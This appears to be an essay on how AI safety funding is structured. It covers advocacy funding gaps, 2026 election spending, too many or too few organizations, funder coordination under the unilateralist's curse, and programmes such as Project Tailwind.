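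Tax law made it harder for advocacy groups to compete for funding. American groups that lobby heavily usually register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Donations to them are not tax-deductible, and many foundations can't give to them. The former employee's best guess was that direct advocacy received about 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent. Because of the tax rules, some of this shortage would have existed even if every grantmaker had lobbying experience.

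One commenter on the essay suspected that leading funders' ties to AI companies made them reluctant to fund pressure on those companies. The author thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to act responsibly and considered lobbying premature. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center more than once, so the field's largest funder could not block the project alone.

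After the closure, the former employee knew of no remaining advocacy group that was developing laws as strong as the center's licensing bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported both the closure and the launch of another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, so advocacy in general was not disappearing.

### The money that arrived in 2026

Opponents of regulation helped bring in new donors on the other side. In August 2025, a political committee called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said he began giving after seeing the committee's early activity. He worried that politicians would be afraid to speak about AI if only one side had money (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

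By mid-October 2026, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's election campaigns, according to Curi. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that another new committee, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53.

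Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by then, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had championed RAISE in New York. Bores lost, but the winner later called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

Green-Lowe's warning that the center's closure would make things harder for later advocates therefore looks too pessimistic, at least about money. Many of the new donors were individuals, including employees of AI companies, who could give without waiting for a foundation's programme officer to approve a grant. But the money came when it did largely because of Leading the Future and public alarm about AI incidents, so the timing doesn't show that the center's work helped later advocates raise it.

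Older organizations also helped newcomers start. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in 2026 with more than 50 member organizations, plans to coordinate policy work across states, Congress and other countries. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute has worked on AI risk since 2014 and is on the coalition's steering committee.

This money only partly fills the gap that the center left. Election spending can put sympathetic people in office, but someone still has to draft a licensing bill and explain it to their staff. Most of the money also came late, more than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By then, California and New York had agreed on the wording that Congress is now considering.

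## How can a field stay open to better newcomers, and at what cost?

Changes that let better newcomers into a field will let in worse ones too. This includes making it easier to start new groups, which people who worry about crowding out usually want. Some proposals ought to fail, and a field can have too many groups. The downside of such a change depends on how much damage the worse newcomers can do.

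### When another group leaves less for research

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that free entry can produce too many companies for much the same reason it produced too many charities in Rose-Ackerman's model. Each newcomer pays a fixed cost to start and ignores the sales it takes from the others.

In a simple version of the model, where companies sell identical products, the number that enter (n) and the best number (m) satisfy (n + 1)² = (m + 1)³. Seven companies enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The losses are proportionally smaller, at 7.8 percent of the value the market could create in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second.

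The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose funders have $10 million a year for one problem and divide it equally among whatever groups exist. Each group spends $500,000 on a director, an office and accountants before it does any research. An approach's output is the square root of its research spending in millions of dollars.

| Groups | Research money per group | Total output if all use one approach | Total output if each has its own |
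|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.5 million | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | $1.5 million | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | $500,000 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 15 | $167,000 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 19 | $26,000 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The best number of groups is one if they would all do the same thing and ten if each would try something different. In both cases, founders can keep starting groups until there are 19. An eleventh group with its own approach would produce 0.64 units, which looks worthwhile to its founder, but the other ten would together produce 0.68 units less because each would have less money.

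Mankiw and Whinston found that variety can reverse the result. A new kind of product may be worth more to customers than they pay for it, so too few companies may enter. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras showed in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) that there is always too little entry when newcomers bring business to other companies. A new AI safety group that interests a wealthy person in the problem may similarly bring in funding for other groups.

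So AI safety is most likely to have too many groups where similar ones compete for the same funder's money, and it seems to have too few elsewhere. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (posting as lukeprog, 2025) wrote that most helpful activities probably had no significant project behind them. His examples included tracking AI incidents, monitoring deployed AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and building technology to verify treaties. He blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. He had a reason to stress them, since he was recruiting people to find founders, and he acknowledged that small efforts were under way in some of these areas.

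### When the most optimistic funder decides

Lewars raised the unilateralist's curse as an objection to having many funders. When many people are each able to do something harmful, it can happen because just one of them misjudges the harm, even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the release of wild rabbits in Australia as an example. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and a landowner named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

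In the earlier comparison, going from one independent funder to five raised the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from 10 percent to 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5).

Consultation lowers this chance because a funder that learns four others have refused can ask what it has missed. The benefit depends on how many funders must agree. The table uses the same error rates as that comparison.

| Who must approve | Chance that a good project goes ahead | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead |
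|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 1% |
| All five | 8% | almost 0% |

Five funders who wait for a second approval do better than a single funder on both counts, but only if they make different mistakes. If all five rely on the same adviser, they do no better than one.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the opposite danger, shown in the last row, that one pessimist can block something good. This danger grows when donors treat anyone else's refusal as a reason to refuse.

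Funders who can't consult each other can demand stronger evidence instead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a project's true value varies around zero, and each person's estimate contains an error of similar size. If only one person can launch the project, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is positive. If any of four people can launch it without the others, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

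This caution has drawbacks. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. In AI safety, the right amount of caution depends on how much harm a project could do. A failed research project usually wastes only money, so one enthusiastic funder should be enough. A clumsy lobbying campaign or a published method for making weapons could do lasting damage, so a funder should wait for a second opinion before supporting projects with such risks.

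Some donors already share opinions. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform where donors can see every application and almost every evaluation before committing money, and where evaluators debate the proposals. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round, so neither gains as much by waiting for the other to pay. For a $400,000 project, a donor giving $30 million would pay $300,000 and a donor giving $10 million would pay $100,000. The platform and its evaluators take 5 percent of the grants. Each donor still decides alone, so one optimist can fund a project that everyone else opposes.

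### How to stop an announcement from reserving a problem

A group that announces a project can reduce the harm by saying what it will not do, as 80,000 Hours did before Probably Good started. It can also set a deadline, for instance by promising a first database of AI incidents by June and inviting others to take over if it misses that date. In the ten-year example, the field loses 100 units a year when an announced project produces nothing but keeps a better group away. A one-year deadline limits the loss to 100 units, while without a deadline it could reach 800.

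A group has little reason to enforce its own deadline, and companies can also stay open too long. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends Mankiw and Whinston's model to markets where demand may fall and companies can recover some of their fixed costs by closing. It finds that too few of them close voluntarily. A company that stays open ignores the sales its rivals would gain if it left, and the director of a stalled charity may likewise ignore what somebody else could do with its grant.

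Funders can make it easier for a stalled group to give up a problem. They could offer six months of salaries if the group publishes what it learned, hands over its data and tells people that the problem is open again. This means paying for failure, and it could tempt a group to quit just before it would have succeeded. But without such an offer, other researchers may never see what a group learned. Most of MIRI's failed research programme, for example, stayed private.

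Founders also need to know which projects are still active. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of projects seeking funding, meant partly to show whether a project already has enough money or needs another $30,000 to survive. If the database also recorded when each group last reported progress, a founder could tell whether an apparent competitor was still active.

### Does Project Tailwind cure the problem or extend it?

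In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to start new AI safety groups. Its *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. Until recently AI had nothing similar.

The funding comes in stages, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

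| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Build a large organization or programme | No set period |

Individuals can get pre-seed money before they register an organization, and they can ask for next-stage funding after three months if the work is going well. Coefficient Giving wants founders to pay competitive salaries. It has published a list of projects that its grantmakers want to fund, but founders can propose others. The list's introduction, *Build something important*, says that people may already be working on a listed problem and that existing teams can apply too. This should make founders less likely to avoid a problem because it seems taken.

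Coefficient advises founders to talk to anyone already working on their problem, and to consider starting a team inside an existing organization rather than a new one. This could prevent a lot of duplication. It also gives incumbents an early chance to hire a potential rival or talk them out of competing.

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grant decisions. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Within 12 days of a first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions help founders who are living on savings, but when fewer people decide, each person's blind spots have more effect on what gets funded.

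Tailwind will probably produce more new groups, including more that depend on Coefficient. Coefficient lists the ideas, chooses the founders and decides a year or so later whether to keep funding them. Founders it rejects still have few other sources of large grants. Coefficient also does not expect to answer everyone and automatically discards proposals that its systems judge AI-generated, so some founders won't know that they were turned down through bad luck and not because their proposal was unconvincing.

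Coefficient is also helping established groups expand. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Either sum would pay for 34 maximum-size pre-seed grants. These groups may well be the better investment, but the funding will also make them harder for newcomers to match.

Coefficient could show how open the call was by publishing how many of the founders its staff already knew and how many had ideas not on its list. It could later report how many had found another main funder.

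Coefficient Giving has tried a different approach in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" offers new grantmaking funds from $200,000 to more than $50 million each. Coefficient expects to support at least 13 funds and will consider whether each could attract and spend $100 million or more from other donors. This is close to what Lewars wants. An AI safety version would do more than Tailwind to reduce dependence on one funder, although the new funds would start with Coefficient's money and might hire people who think like its staff.

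A newcomer can also spread the risk by raising money from several funders. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage to promote independent audits of AI companies, sought $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million from Coefficient and at least seven other backers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Other newcomers may find this harder, because few founders have Brundage's contacts.

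### What open calls cost

Open calls reach people whom grantmakers don't know, but most applicants put work into proposals that aren't funded. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

A Coefficient Giving investigation typically takes an applicant about 20 hours. If all 800 applicants had spent that long, the total would have been 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. If everyone instead spent one hour on a first application and only the 101 shortlisted applicants spent 20 more, the total would be about 2,800 hours. The Astralis Foundation designed its call this way, with a first application that should take under an hour.

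Ordinary calls for proposals also favour people who are good at both inventing projects and running them. The forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests judging the two separately. Its example is a call by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which accepts ideas from people who don't expect to carry them out. Someone who has a good idea but doesn't want to manage people can then contribute, though the funder still has to find a founder.

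Finding people who want to be founders may be the easier part. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) is an organizer's account of launching a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to start AI safety groups. After two days it had five sign-ups, three of them spam. Five days later it had 30 participants and was turning people away. This shows plenty of interest, but not how many participants could run an organization.

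### Paying researchers to try something else

New groups won't broaden a field's ideas if they all pursue the same agenda. The example of agendas A and B suggested that a sponsor should support a rival approach early, before the popular one gets too far ahead. Evidence from medical research suggests that getting researchers to change direction later is expensive.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on topics it chose. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the NIH would have to increase funding fourfold, or by $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, a fairly small change.

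Familiarity with a topic mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity between past work and the new topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that wants a rival approach should therefore look first for people already working on something close to it, or students who have not yet specialized.

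At Myers's price, the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute would get ten scientists to change their research topics slightly for one year. Mathematicians may be cheaper to redirect, since they have no laboratories to re-equip. Myers also found that the NIH's targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose work may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

Funders can also give researchers enough time and security to change direction themselves. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute funded people rather than projects, usually for five years at a time, and tolerated early failure. The NIH reviewed specific projects on shorter cycles and was less forgiving.

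The institute's scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks. But the institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to succeed, and its generous budgets may explain part of the difference.

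If the result carries over to AI safety, Tailwind's pre-seed grants are long enough to show whether a team works well together, but probably too short to test a new research agenda. Five-year grants would be better for that, but they would commit money for longer, often to people who already have a strong record, and leave less for newcomers in the meantime.

An institute with a fixed closing date is one compromise. Suppose a funder promises a group ten years of support and no renewal. Its researchers have time to fail and recover, and others in the field know when the money and staff will become available. But good people will start looking for jobs in the eighth or ninth year, and a successful team will have to break up or move elsewhere.

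Reviewers can also make research too cautious. Nautilus' *Why is biomedical research so conservative* describes concerns that low success rates for NIH applications favour people who can guarantee results over those with riskier, potentially groundbreaking ideas. Reviewers from outside AI safety have less at stake in its established agendas, but they may reject a good idea because they don't know the problem it solves.

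Another option is a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes. This lets the most optimistic reviewer decide, which makes sense for research that can't do much harm if it fails. The Institute for Progress proposes that science agencies test the idea by giving golden tickets to randomly chosen panels and tracking the results. An AI safety funder with hundreds of applications could run the same experiment, setting aside perhaps 5 percent of its budget for golden tickets.

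### What to check before starting or expanding

A founder can begin by asking the people already working on a problem what they have finished in the past six months and what they don't plan to work on, since an old announcement from them is not a good reason to stay away.

The founder can then work out whether a separate organization is worth its overheads. Suppose a team has a $2 million grant. It would spend $500,000 on administration as a new nonprofit, or $150,000 if an established group hosted it. Independence would therefore leave $1.5 million for research instead of $1.85 million, and the team would need to get about 23 percent more out of each dollar to justify it. That may be realistic if the established group would push the team towards its own agenda.

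A founder can also ask funders where the money would otherwise go. Taking money that would have sat in an account for a year does the field little harm. If a funder refuses, the founder should find out whether it saw a danger or had no time to review the proposal. Several independent warnings about lasting damage are a good reason to stop, even if another funder has said yes.

An established group that wants to expand has different things to check:

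- Is a smaller group already doing this work, and could it do more with the same money?
- Would the people it plans to hire otherwise start something or join a newcomer?
- What result, by what date, would make it drop the project and hand over its data and contacts?
- Have former employees or unsuccessful applicants avoided a project because they expected the group to do it? They may be more candid if someone else asks them.

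Funders will sometimes ask an established group for its opinion of a possible rival. The group should disclose its conflict of interest and put its objections in writing, so that the funder can show them to the applicant and hear a reply.
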